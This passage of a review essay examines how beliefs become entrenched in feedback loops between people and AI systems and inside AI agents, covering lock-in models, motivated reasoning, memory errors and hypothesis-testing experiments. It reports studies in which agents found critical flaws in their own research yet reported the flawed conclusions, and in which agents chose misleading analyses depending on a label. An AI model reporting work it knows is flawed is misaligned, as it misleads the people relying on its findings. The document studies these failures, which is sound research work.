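A similar loop can run through people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets "sad".

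The program amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If the faces don't help predict which answer people will choose, the most accurate strategy is to predict the more common answer every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with labels that were random except that 53% were "sad", and the program called every set sad. When they put the same small bias into otherwise accurate labels, the program reproduced it without amplifying it.

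Next, a new group judged faces, saw the program's answer after each judgement and could then change their own. Their initial judgements went from 51% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They made these judgements before seeing the program's answer for that face, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

When people took the program's place in the chain, the bias did not grow. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the program but only 11% of disagreements with another person. Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels to separate the effect of the program's answers from the effect of believing they came from a program. "Sad" judgements reached 55% in the last block whether people saw AI answers labelled as human or human answers labelled as AI, so both the answers and the label mattered.

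The effect also appeared in a task where people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points increased people's overestimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up, 50 new people worked only with the biased algorithm, and their bias averaged 5 points and grew over time. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. In another experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterward, they were more likely than before to pick a white man as the probable financial manager.

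These are good experiments on how a biased AI affects people, but they cover only one pass through the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the program on the second group's answers, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would keep growing. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites the experiments as evidence for feedback loops, alongside a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues. That study found that flattering AI responses can make users trust the AI more and take less responsibility in conflicts, which is a related effect but not a replication.

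### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) objects that much of the earlier evidence comes from artificial tasks such as classifying images. It proposes that the whole loop operates in society, where language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people who treat the models as independent sources, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from new data. It hypothesizes that this eventually leads a population to settle on false beliefs.

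Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same number. Each user keeps taking measurements and also learns from the AI, which learns from all of them. Users don't realise that the AI's opinion already contains their own. Suppose there are 100 users, and the users and the AI count each other's evidence at a fifth of its stated weight. If each user starts with one unit of evidence, the AI collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each user gets back 20 × 0.2 = 4. Each round multiplies the evidence by four, so after ten rounds the original unit counts more than a million times. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the repeated evidence increasingly outweighs them.

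In general, the group locks in a false value if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. If the expression is at or below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

"False" here means only that the group will not settle on exactly the right number, which is what Qiu and colleagues prove. The error may be small. If 100 users make independent errors, the average of their early measurements, which dominate the result, is about ten times as accurate as a single measurement. The group would be far too confident in an answer that is close to correct. As with majority voting, the outcome is much worse if users start with the same error.

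Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a controversial topic. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topic. The simulation therefore shows how lock-in could happen but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

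For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT models. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, diversity on these subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches to a new model version that they could study.

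A sudden change on the date of a switch to a new model version is better evidence of the model's influence than a gradual decline, because most other influences on users change slowly. But new versions differ from old ones in many ways, and a switch may change who uses the model and what they use it for. When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

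Even if the updates reduced diversity, that wouldn't prove the loop exists. Users might have asked about fewer subjects because the new version was better at a few tasks, not because their beliefs had changed. The data also can't show that the new version was trained on beliefs the old one had influenced, or that anyone would now resist contrary evidence. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's responses for some users but not others.

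## Do AI agents entrench their own conclusions?

An AI system can learn from its own output without being retrained. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as a search engine. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, but before each new step it rereads what it has written, and many agents also save notes for later tasks. A wrong conclusion early on can therefore affect everything that follows.

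### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues measure entrenchment within a single stretch of reasoning. Their Martingale Score is the slope β₁ from the first section, which measures how strongly a model's belief changes depend on its starting belief. Suppose the slope is 0.1, and a model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.4 on another. On average, its update on the first question will be 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04 higher than its update on the second. For example, it might go up by 0.02 on the first and down by 0.02 on the second. The published scores are per reasoning step, so the effect can build up. At a constant slope of 0.1, the gap between the two beliefs would grow from 0.4 to about 0.64 after five steps.

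The researchers used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. These models came out between May 2024 and April 2025, so they are well behind today's. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned the answer a probability after each step.

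When the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought), the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, type of question and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. For paper review, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086, but their individual results average 0.057. They average 0.086 only if one ignores the minus signs on the three negative scores. Oddly, all three negative scores came from runs in which the researchers told the model to argue only for what it already believed.

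They also tried a "critical thinking" prompt, which told the model it might be wrong and should be very cautious about reinforcing its existing beliefs. The prompt made almost no difference. The average score was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no special instructions, and the margin of error on each score was several times the gap between them. On forecasting alone, the prompt seemed to help, but nearly all the improvement came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and three of the six models got worse.

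Larger slopes went with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured forecasting error by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Set-ups with a slope near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a slope around 0.04 did worse. This link is a correlation that remains after allowing for the model and the prompt, though the researchers call it causal. They also used the slope's absolute value, so overreaction counted the same as entrenchment.

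### What else could tilt the slope

A model that starts out underconfident will get a positive score while it improves. Suppose that 80% of the answers it rates at 70% are right, and 20% of those it rates at 30%. If reasoning moves its 70% ratings to 72% and its 30% ratings to 28%, its slope is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1 and its forecasts have become more accurate. Underconfidence can't fully explain the scores on forecasting questions, where higher scores went with larger errors. But the highest average score was on r/ChangeMyView, where there are no right answers to check against. He et al. also found that, overall, reasoning moved models slightly towards the truth more often than away from it.

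Errors in measuring the prior push the slope the other way. If the judge overestimates a model's starting belief, the prior looks too high and the change that follows looks too low, which makes the model seem to have moved back. If errors at the start are unrelated to errors at the end, the result is:

measured slope = (true slope × V − N) / (V + N)

V is the variance of the true priors across questions, and N is the variance of the errors in measuring them. Suppose the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors have one of 0.08. A true slope of 0.1 would then be measured as almost exactly zero. He et al. may therefore have understated entrenchment, and a negative slope in other studies may be due entirely to measurement error. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) raises the related problem that researchers who see a model's beliefs only through sampled answers can't easily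 tell a change of belief from random variation in the samples.

The score may also partly reflect the beliefs of the judge, GPT-4o, which is told to give its own assessment, as an outside observer, after reading each step. A positive slope could therefore arise partly because one-sided arguments persuade GPT-4o. Other AI judges and two people gave broadly similar ratings, but each person rated at most 20 problems.

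*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* corrects the score for measurement noise and applies it to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The models chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, saw the results and chose again. Even after the correction, the slope was negative at every step, so these models overreacted to new data. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues, whose models received no new evidence while they reasoned. A model may become more convinced of an opinion as it reasons without new evidence, yet still drop that opinion too readily when results arrive.

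These agents also got stuck by repeatedly choosing experiments close to the ones they had already tried. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to more unusual choices. When the researchers removed the history of past experiments from the prompt, the agents explored again. Such an agent would pass a test for stubborn beliefs but could still miss a better option unlike anything it had tried.

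Short tests may also overstate how well models update their beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates were roughly Bayesian early in an interaction but became less so as it went on.

### The same data under different labels

It is hard to tell from a model's reasoning how far its belief should have moved, so Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical data under different labels. The agents used four models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) and completed 1,800 runs in the main experiment.

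In the medical task, each agent analysed 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure causes a type of throat cancer. The records were the same in every run, but the exposure was labelled alcohol in some, COVID-19 vaccination in others, and only "exposure X" in the rest. Yang had constructed the data so that the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. The records also included medical visits and medication use from after the exposure, and an analysis that adjusts for these understates the effect or misses it.

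All four agents had rated alcohol beforehand as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely. Three of them then generally concluded that alcohol caused the cancer and that vaccination did not. GLM-5.2 found an effect in every alcohol run but in only 12% of vaccine runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts barely depended on the label. The results were similar when agents looked for fraud in an election, supposedly in Venezuela or the United States, and when they estimated the chances of an invasion, supposedly of Cyprus or Taiwan. The label did affect GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat in the election task, though.

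Different verdicts can be reasonable, because a good Bayesian needs stronger evidence for a more surprising claim. But some agents also analysed the data differently depending on the label. After running the correct analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran on average about one more command when the label was alcohol and 4.5 more commands when it was vaccination. It also chose the misleading adjustment much more often for vaccines.

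The agent may have had a medical reason to think that vaccine data need this adjustment. To test this, Yang made a second dataset in which the exposure has no effect but the same adjustment makes it appear to have one. An agent with a medical reason would still use the adjustment more for vaccines, while an agent protecting its prior would now use it more for alcohol. The table shows how often each agent chose the misleading adjustment for its final answer.

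| Agent | Real effect, alcohol | Real effect, vaccine | No effect, alcohol | No effect, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reversed their choices, as motivated reasoning would predict. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.8 because it never chose the adjustment on the second dataset. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right.

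Even an agent that reasons like a perfect Bayesian can mislead the person who asked for the analysis. A client who already doubts that vaccines cause cancer may read the agent's report as independent support, when it partly reflects the same doubt in the agent's prior. This is the same double-counting error as before, with the agent's prior in place of the teacher's first impression.

In Yang's test of GLM-5.2, clearer instructions reduced the problem. Instructing the agent to estimate the total effect of the exposure raised the share of vaccine runs that found an effect from 12% to 28%. Also labelling the visits and medication as "post-exposure" raised it to 46%. The share for alcohol was still 100%.

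### Searching from a wrong start

In Yang's experiments the agents brought their own opinions, but a user can also supply a wrong one. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models search small collections of documents about fictional people and events. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster model in the same family. The suggestion did not lower accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5.

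After a wrong suggestion, the GPT-5.6 models made mistakes largely because they were less likely to find any document that contradicted it. The likelihood fell by 41 percentage points for Sol and 55.5 for Luna. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found contrary documents about as often as before, but their accuracy still fell by 15 to 22 points. They must have gone wrong later, when deciding which documents to open or how to interpret them.

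GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent in Yang's experiments but one of the worst here, so an agent that passes one test of bias may fail another. Some of the drop may also come from deference to the user, which is a different problem from an agent's attachment to its own conclusion.

Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments comes closer to self-entrenchment. They started each agent with a record of either ten steps along a dead end or equally long neutral work. The dead-end record made Qwen3-Next, a model from 2025, 63.5 percentage points less likely to switch to a productive strategy than the neutral record did, although it should have encouraged the agent to try something else. The drop was 15 points in Claude Opus 5 and 5 points in GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers detected no difference between agents told that the earlier work was their own and those told that it was someone else's. People,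 by contrast, seem to favour results that confirm their choices only when they made those choices freely. The agents probably stick to a dead end because it fills the text in front of them, rather than to defend a decision.

### Noticing a problem and keeping the conclusion

An agent can also find contrary evidence, understand it and still not change its answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on rules about made-up things, with exceptions that arrived one at a time. The task is like learning that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and then that Tweety is a penguin. The researchers compared a model's accuracy when a new fact supported its current answer with its accuracy when the fact overturned it, and called the difference the bias gap.

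GPT-5.1, from November 2025, had a gap of 0.94 on one type of problem and revised its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B, from April 2025, had a gap of 0.67, which fell to 0.008 when it reasoned at length before answering. But reasoning first does not reliably remove the gap, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and had a gap of 0.67. The test is sensitive to small changes too. One Gemma 4 model showed no bias until the researchers swapped the order of two questions, which raised its gap to 0.26.

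The gap may reflect a habit of repeating answers rather than attachment to a belief. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right whenever the new fact supported that answer and wrong whenever the fact overturned it, so its gap would be 1. Researchers who study human learning also have trouble telling a bias from a habit.

When a new fact overturned its conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time, but it revised the conclusion correctly only 20% of the time.

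Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found something similar in much longer tasks. Eight agent systems, running on models that included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each attempted 100 research projects from hypothesis to final report. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work but reported the same conclusion anyway. In one run, the agent realized its baseline was broken, didn't make the one-line change that would have fixed it, and opened its abstract with the faulty claim.

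An AI judge produced these figures. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but the researchers consider this kind of label less certain than most others. The agents may also have been completing the task rather than defending a belief, since nothing stopped them from submitting a report with a known flaw. Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software could reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim.

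Sometimes an agent overlooks even a plain observation. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sees a knife on a countertop and then goes looking for a knife. They call this failure to update "belief inertia". To find its source, they took 100 such cases from agents they had trained on simulated household tasks, and measured how strongly each agent leaned towards "yes" or "no" on a question about the overlooked fact. Before acting, the agents leaned neither way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer, and seeing the result barely changed this. That last finding is partly due to selection, because the researchers had picked cases in which the agent ignored the result. The more informative finding is that the wrong belief came from what the agent expected its own action to do.

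Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what happened, and only then update its picture of the situation. With DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025, success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 47.6% to 49.8%. When the agent reflected several times instead, it succeeded on 46.3%, slightly less than with neither method. The standard version of this test has 134 tasks, so these differences are only a few tasks. The method helped small Qwen models more when the researchers trained them to use it, with an average gain of about 10 points.

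### Mistakes that an agent saves

An agent that overlooks a knife wastes a few steps, but a wrong note in its memory can affect every later task. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service, API X, time out several times. The agent saves the note "API X failed", though the service may only have been busy. Like the recruiter who stopped hiring from a college, the agent now avoids the service and never gets the result that would correct its note.

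Their system, BeliefMem, stores rival conclusions side by side, for example that the service is broken and that it is temporarily overloaded. Each conclusion has its own probability p. When new evidence of strength s supports a conclusion, its probability becomes:

new p = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − s), up to a maximum of 0.99

If "API X is broken" starts at 0.7 and each further timeout has a strength of 0.7, the probability rises to 0.91, 0.97, and then 0.99. The cap keeps any conclusion from becoming certain, in the spirit of Cromwell's rule. Evidence for a contradictory conclusion cuts the probability to 0.25, so a single successful request can undo the effect of any number of failures.

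The formula treats every timeout as independent evidence, which is doubtful if they all happened during the same brief outage. More importantly, somebody still has to make the request that might succeed. BeliefMem gives the agent a reminder that the service might work, but it doesn't set a time to try again, as an expiry date on the note would.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on household tasks with Qwen3-Next-80B (September 2025). The agent succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best memory system and 22.4% without memory. When BeliefMem kept only the most likely conclusion about each thing, success fell to 28.7%. When it kept the alternatives but hid their probabilities from the agent, success was 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from showing the agent the alternatives. BeliefMem also came first on questions about long conversations, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini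 (both 2024), but by only 1.4 to 3.2 points on a 100-point scale.

None of this tests the API X problem directly. The researchers built the memory for the household tasks from expert runs before the test began, so the agent's own avoidance could not distort it. In a separate experiment, they picked out 102 badly wrong notes and fed the system a mix of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many notes as a memory that stored single conclusions. But the researchers supplied those observations, whereas an agent that avoids API X never gets new ones.

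Other notes are wrong from the moment the agent writes them. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied agents that write a diagnosis after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. They analysed existing logs of GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, on 134 household tasks. On 16 of these tasks, at least half of the agent's later diagnoses were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 diagnoses for these 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave, even though every attempt began with the correct instructions. Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation".

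Erasing the agent's bad notes helped it solve only 2 of the 16 tasks, each in one attempt instead of seven or eight. The other 14 remained unsolved after ten attempts, which suggests that bad notes were not the main obstacle. The researchers conclude that these tasks were too hard for the model. However, the paper is inconsistent about the original runs. It counts none of the 16 tasks as solved, but also lists how many attempts each one took to solve, in one case only two. If the agent did solve them with its bad notes, the notes were less harmful than the paper suggests.

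Dixit and colleagues then used a program, rather than the agent, to list the actions in the log that had achieved nothing or that the agent kept repeating. The agent was shown this list before it wrote its diagnosis of what had gone wrong. The share of diagnoses that named the right object rose from zero to 86%, but this overstates the improvement because the new prompt also restated the task prominently. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory.

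More specific feedback may still help. Dixit and colleagues looked at three kinds of task where the agent learned only whether it had passed or failed, and it got stuck in 32% to 82% of the cases they examined. On programming problems, where a failed test showed which input had gone wrong, it got stuck in 4 of 23 cases. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers used a looser definition of "stuck" for one of them.

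Part of the problem was a weak model. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, named the right object in all 142 of its diagnoses without help from the log, although it still solved only 2 of the 16 tasks. Newer agents are therefore unlikely to mistake a mug for a tomato 14 times in a row, but they may still save subtler misdiagnoses that a check for the right object would not catch.

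## Does looking for contrary evidence loosen a belief?

A recruiter who might be wrong about a college, or an agent that might have saved a wrong diagnosis, could look for evidence against that belief. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason tested whether intelligent adults do this without prompting. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, he said whether it fitted. He told them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

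The rule was that the numbers increase, but most students thought of something narrower. One tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, got a yes each time, and announced that each number is two more than the last. Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. The first announcements of 22 others were wrong, and one student never announced a rule.

Wason compared each set of numbers with the reasons the student had given so far. The six successful students averaged 1.79 sets that contradicted a reason for every set that matched, while 22 others averaged 0.24. The six also tried about eight sets before announcing a rule, while the others tried fewer than four. The ratio partly reflects how many ideas a student went through, because a set that contradicts a reason the student has already dropped still counts as a contradiction. So the six may have changed ideas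 often rather than tried to prove themselves wrong.

Some students kept their rule even after Wason told them it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set a student tried still fitted the rule he had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason compares this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on mispronunciation. Still, 10 of the 22 got the rule right at their second announcement. But they had been told they were wrong by an experimenter who knew the answer, and people rarely get that help outside a laboratory.

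### When positive tests work

Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that testing cases that don't fit a guess is not necessarily more likely to prove the guess wrong than testing cases that do. Which tests are likely to prove it wrong depends on how the guess overlaps with the truth. They call the habit of trying cases that fit one's guess a positive test strategy. The table shows what this strategy can achieve for someone who guesses "increasing by two".

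| True rule | Sets that fit the guess | Sets that break the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Can never refute it | 2, 4, 7 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and refutes it | 4, 6, 2 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and refutes it | Can never refute it |

The first row shows Wason's task. The guess lies entirely inside the true rule, so every set that fits the guess gets a yes. In the third row the guess is too broad, and a student who followed the advice to try only sets that contradict it would never discover the error, because those sets break the true rule too.

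Nobody knows in advance which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the better bet. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose the guess picks out about the same share. Then:

chance that a positive test refutes the guess = chance that a negative test refutes it × (1 − p)/p

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would do excellent work. The recruiter's hiring rule also selects 100 people, 60 of them excellent. She has a 40% chance of discovering a mistake if she hires someone the rule selects, but only a 4.4% chance (40 in 900) if she hires someone it rejects. The positive test, hiring someone the rule selects, is nine times as likely to reveal a mistake because excellent applicants are rare and most of the people she rejects are unsuitable.

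The strategy fails when the guess is much narrower than the truth. About one in six sets of three numbers is increasing, but hardly any increase by exactly two. A student who wrote down numbers at random would therefore have had about a one in six chance of refuting "increasing by two" with each set, while a student who tested only sets that increase by two would have had no chance.

Positive tests also let recruiters discover their bad hires, but not the good applicants they rejected. The same asymmetry is behind the hot stove effect. Klayman and Ha point out that an employer may reasonably care more about avoiding bad hires than about missing good ones.

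Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues that changed Wason's task by calling sets that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED". People did much better, even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and tested each with cases that fitted it, which happened to produce the evidence they needed. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* likewise notes that solving the problem doesn't strictly require a strategy of disconfirmation. The students may have lacked a second hypothesis to test.

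### Considering the opposite

Evidence against a belief does little to loosen it if the learner explains the evidence away. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and then judged them weaker. People who do this probably feel they are being rigorous.

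Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried to correct such biases in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One looked at how people interpret new evidence on social issues, and the other at how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told other participants only to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

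In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the plea for fairness did. Participants probably weren't just trying to please the researchers, since the plea for fairness made it more obvious what the researchers hoped to see. A better explanation is that people who already believe they are being fair see nothing to change when asked to be fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific task. The recruiter, for example, could ask whether she would have called the same disappointing project typical if it had come from her favourite college. The critical-thinking prompt that made almost no difference to AI models' entrenchment was closer to the plea for fairness.

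### Asking for too many reasons

Listing many reasons to doubt a belief can loosen it less than listing a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found this in *When Debiasing Backfires*, a study of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. The researchers asked them for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won.

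In the first experiment, students asked for two thoughts gave the other side a 45% chance of having won, while students asked for ten gave it 24%. Those asked for ten produced 6.7 thoughts on average, more than three times as many as the first group, but found their own case less convincing.

In the second experiment, students estimated the chance they would have given the actual winner if they hadn't known the result:

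| What the students knew and did | Estimated chance of the actual result |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew, and listed no thoughts | 58% |
| Knew, and were asked for two thoughts | 54% |
| Knew, and were asked for ten thoughts | 68% |

Asking students for ten thoughts made their hindsight bias worse than doing nothing. Asking for two seemed to reduce it slightly, but with only about 20 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence against asking for ten thoughts than for asking for two.

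Sanna and colleagues think students took the task's difficulty as a sign that there were few other ways the war could have gone. The harder they found the task, the more likely they thought the actual result had been. An earlier experiment by Schwarz and others supports this explanation. People who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves less assertive than people who recalled six, but the pattern reversed when people could blame the difficulty on background music.

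Becoming more confident after failing to find contrary evidence can be reasonable. Suppose the recruiter is 80% sure that a college's graduates are weak, and she runs a search that would turn up a clear counterexample half the time if she were wrong, and never if she were right. If she finds nothing, her odds should rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or about 89%. She also has a 10% chance of finding a counterexample, which would drop her confidence to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 80%, as the martingale property requires, so she shouldn't expect the search to loosen her belief on average.

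How much confidence she gains should depend on how good the search was. If it had only a one in twenty chance of finding an existing counterexample, finding none should move her from 80% to just 81%. The students in the war experiment instead judged their search against a quota of ten that the researchers had picked.

### Language models play the numbers game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave Wason's task to eight language models from 2024 and 2025, all now well behind the best. They ran three of the models both with and without long reasoning before each answer, making eleven set-ups. Each set-up played 80 games covering 16 hidden rules. The starting numbers always fitted several rules. For example, 79, 43, 31 are prime, positive and in decreasing order.

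In each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess at the hidden rule, proposed a set of numbers and learned whether the set fitted the rule, but never whether its guess was right. A game counted as a success if the model stated the correct rule at any point, even if it later changed its guess. The researchers also divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. Unlike Wason's ratio, this one excludes guesses the model has already dropped.

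They then tried two pieces of advice psychologists had developed for people. In "Think-in-Opposites", they told the model to pick one feature of an example and test numbers with the opposite feature. In "Dual-Goal", they used the DAX and MED labels and asked for both rules. The table shows the share of games won under each set-up, with the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests in brackets.

| Model | No advice | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
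|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| **Without reasoning** | | | |
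| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |

Without advice, every set-up preferred tests that fitted its guess. Only about one in eight of the tests run by Qwen3-32B with reasoning didn't fit. Set-ups that ran a larger share of such contrary tests generally won more games, both among those that reasoned and among those that didn't.

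Jhaveri and colleagues report that the advice raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but that average covers only the six set-ups with reasoning. Across all eleven, success rose from about 32% to 39%. Without reasoning, the average started at 19%. Think-in-Opposites raised it to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

The worst case was Qwen3-32B without reasoning, which fell from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal. More than half of this fall came from the model's opening guess, made before any testing, which was right in 22.5% of games without advice and in 10% with it. Under Dual-Goal, its tests led to no further correct rules. Having to state two rules at once seems to have been too much for the model without reasoning. Qwen3-8B without reasoning failed differently. Under Dual-Goal it ran many more contradictory tests, but all its successes were opening guesses, so it apparently couldn't use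 the results.

The ratio is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a model learns. When the three Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they won more games even though they ran a smaller share of contradictory tests. QwQ-32B's win rate rose nine points with Think-in-Opposites, while its ratio hardly changed. Extra reasoning explains some of the gains, since Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn under Dual-Goal. But Qwen3-14B gained 24 points while writing about the same amount as before.

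A smaller experiment suggests that the models struggled partly because they had too few alternative rules to consider. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Without advice, the models' ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, higher than Think-in-Opposites had achieved in the main game. The advice raised the ratios to between 0.92 and 2.05, but success rose by nine points for the smallest model and by two points or not at all for the others. The researchers think this version was too easy for the advice to matter much, and a game of four tests isn't directly comparable with one of 45. Still, the result fits the DAX and MED experiment with people, where having a second rule to test was enough.

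### Training the habit in

To get models to test their guesses without a reminder, Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests the models had proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites advice, but left the advice out of the prompt. On new rules, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above its score with the advice. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 21% to 35%, a gain that just missed statistical significance.

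The smaller model improved most, to 59%, when it imitated the larger model's tests under Think-in-Opposites. Imitating the larger model's ordinary tests brought it to 44%, so much of the gain came from imitating a better model.

The researchers then tried the trained models on a task where the player has to work out which objects switch on a machine and how they combine. Qwen3-32B's success rose from 57% to 77%, although it had trained only on numbers. The untrained model did better still, at 86%, when given the advice directly. Qwen3-8B barely changed, from 32% to 34%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B ran more contradictory tests when given the advice, but its success fell from 64% to 56%.

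The last test used competition math problems. Whenever a model got one wrong, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. After training on the number-triples game, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of one set of problems, up from 33%, and 40% of a harder set, up from 30%. Qwen3-32B's gains were small enough to be due to chance. The training seems to have made the smaller model more willing to abandon a failed approach, even on problems unlike the game.

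### Can a model correct itself by reflection alone?

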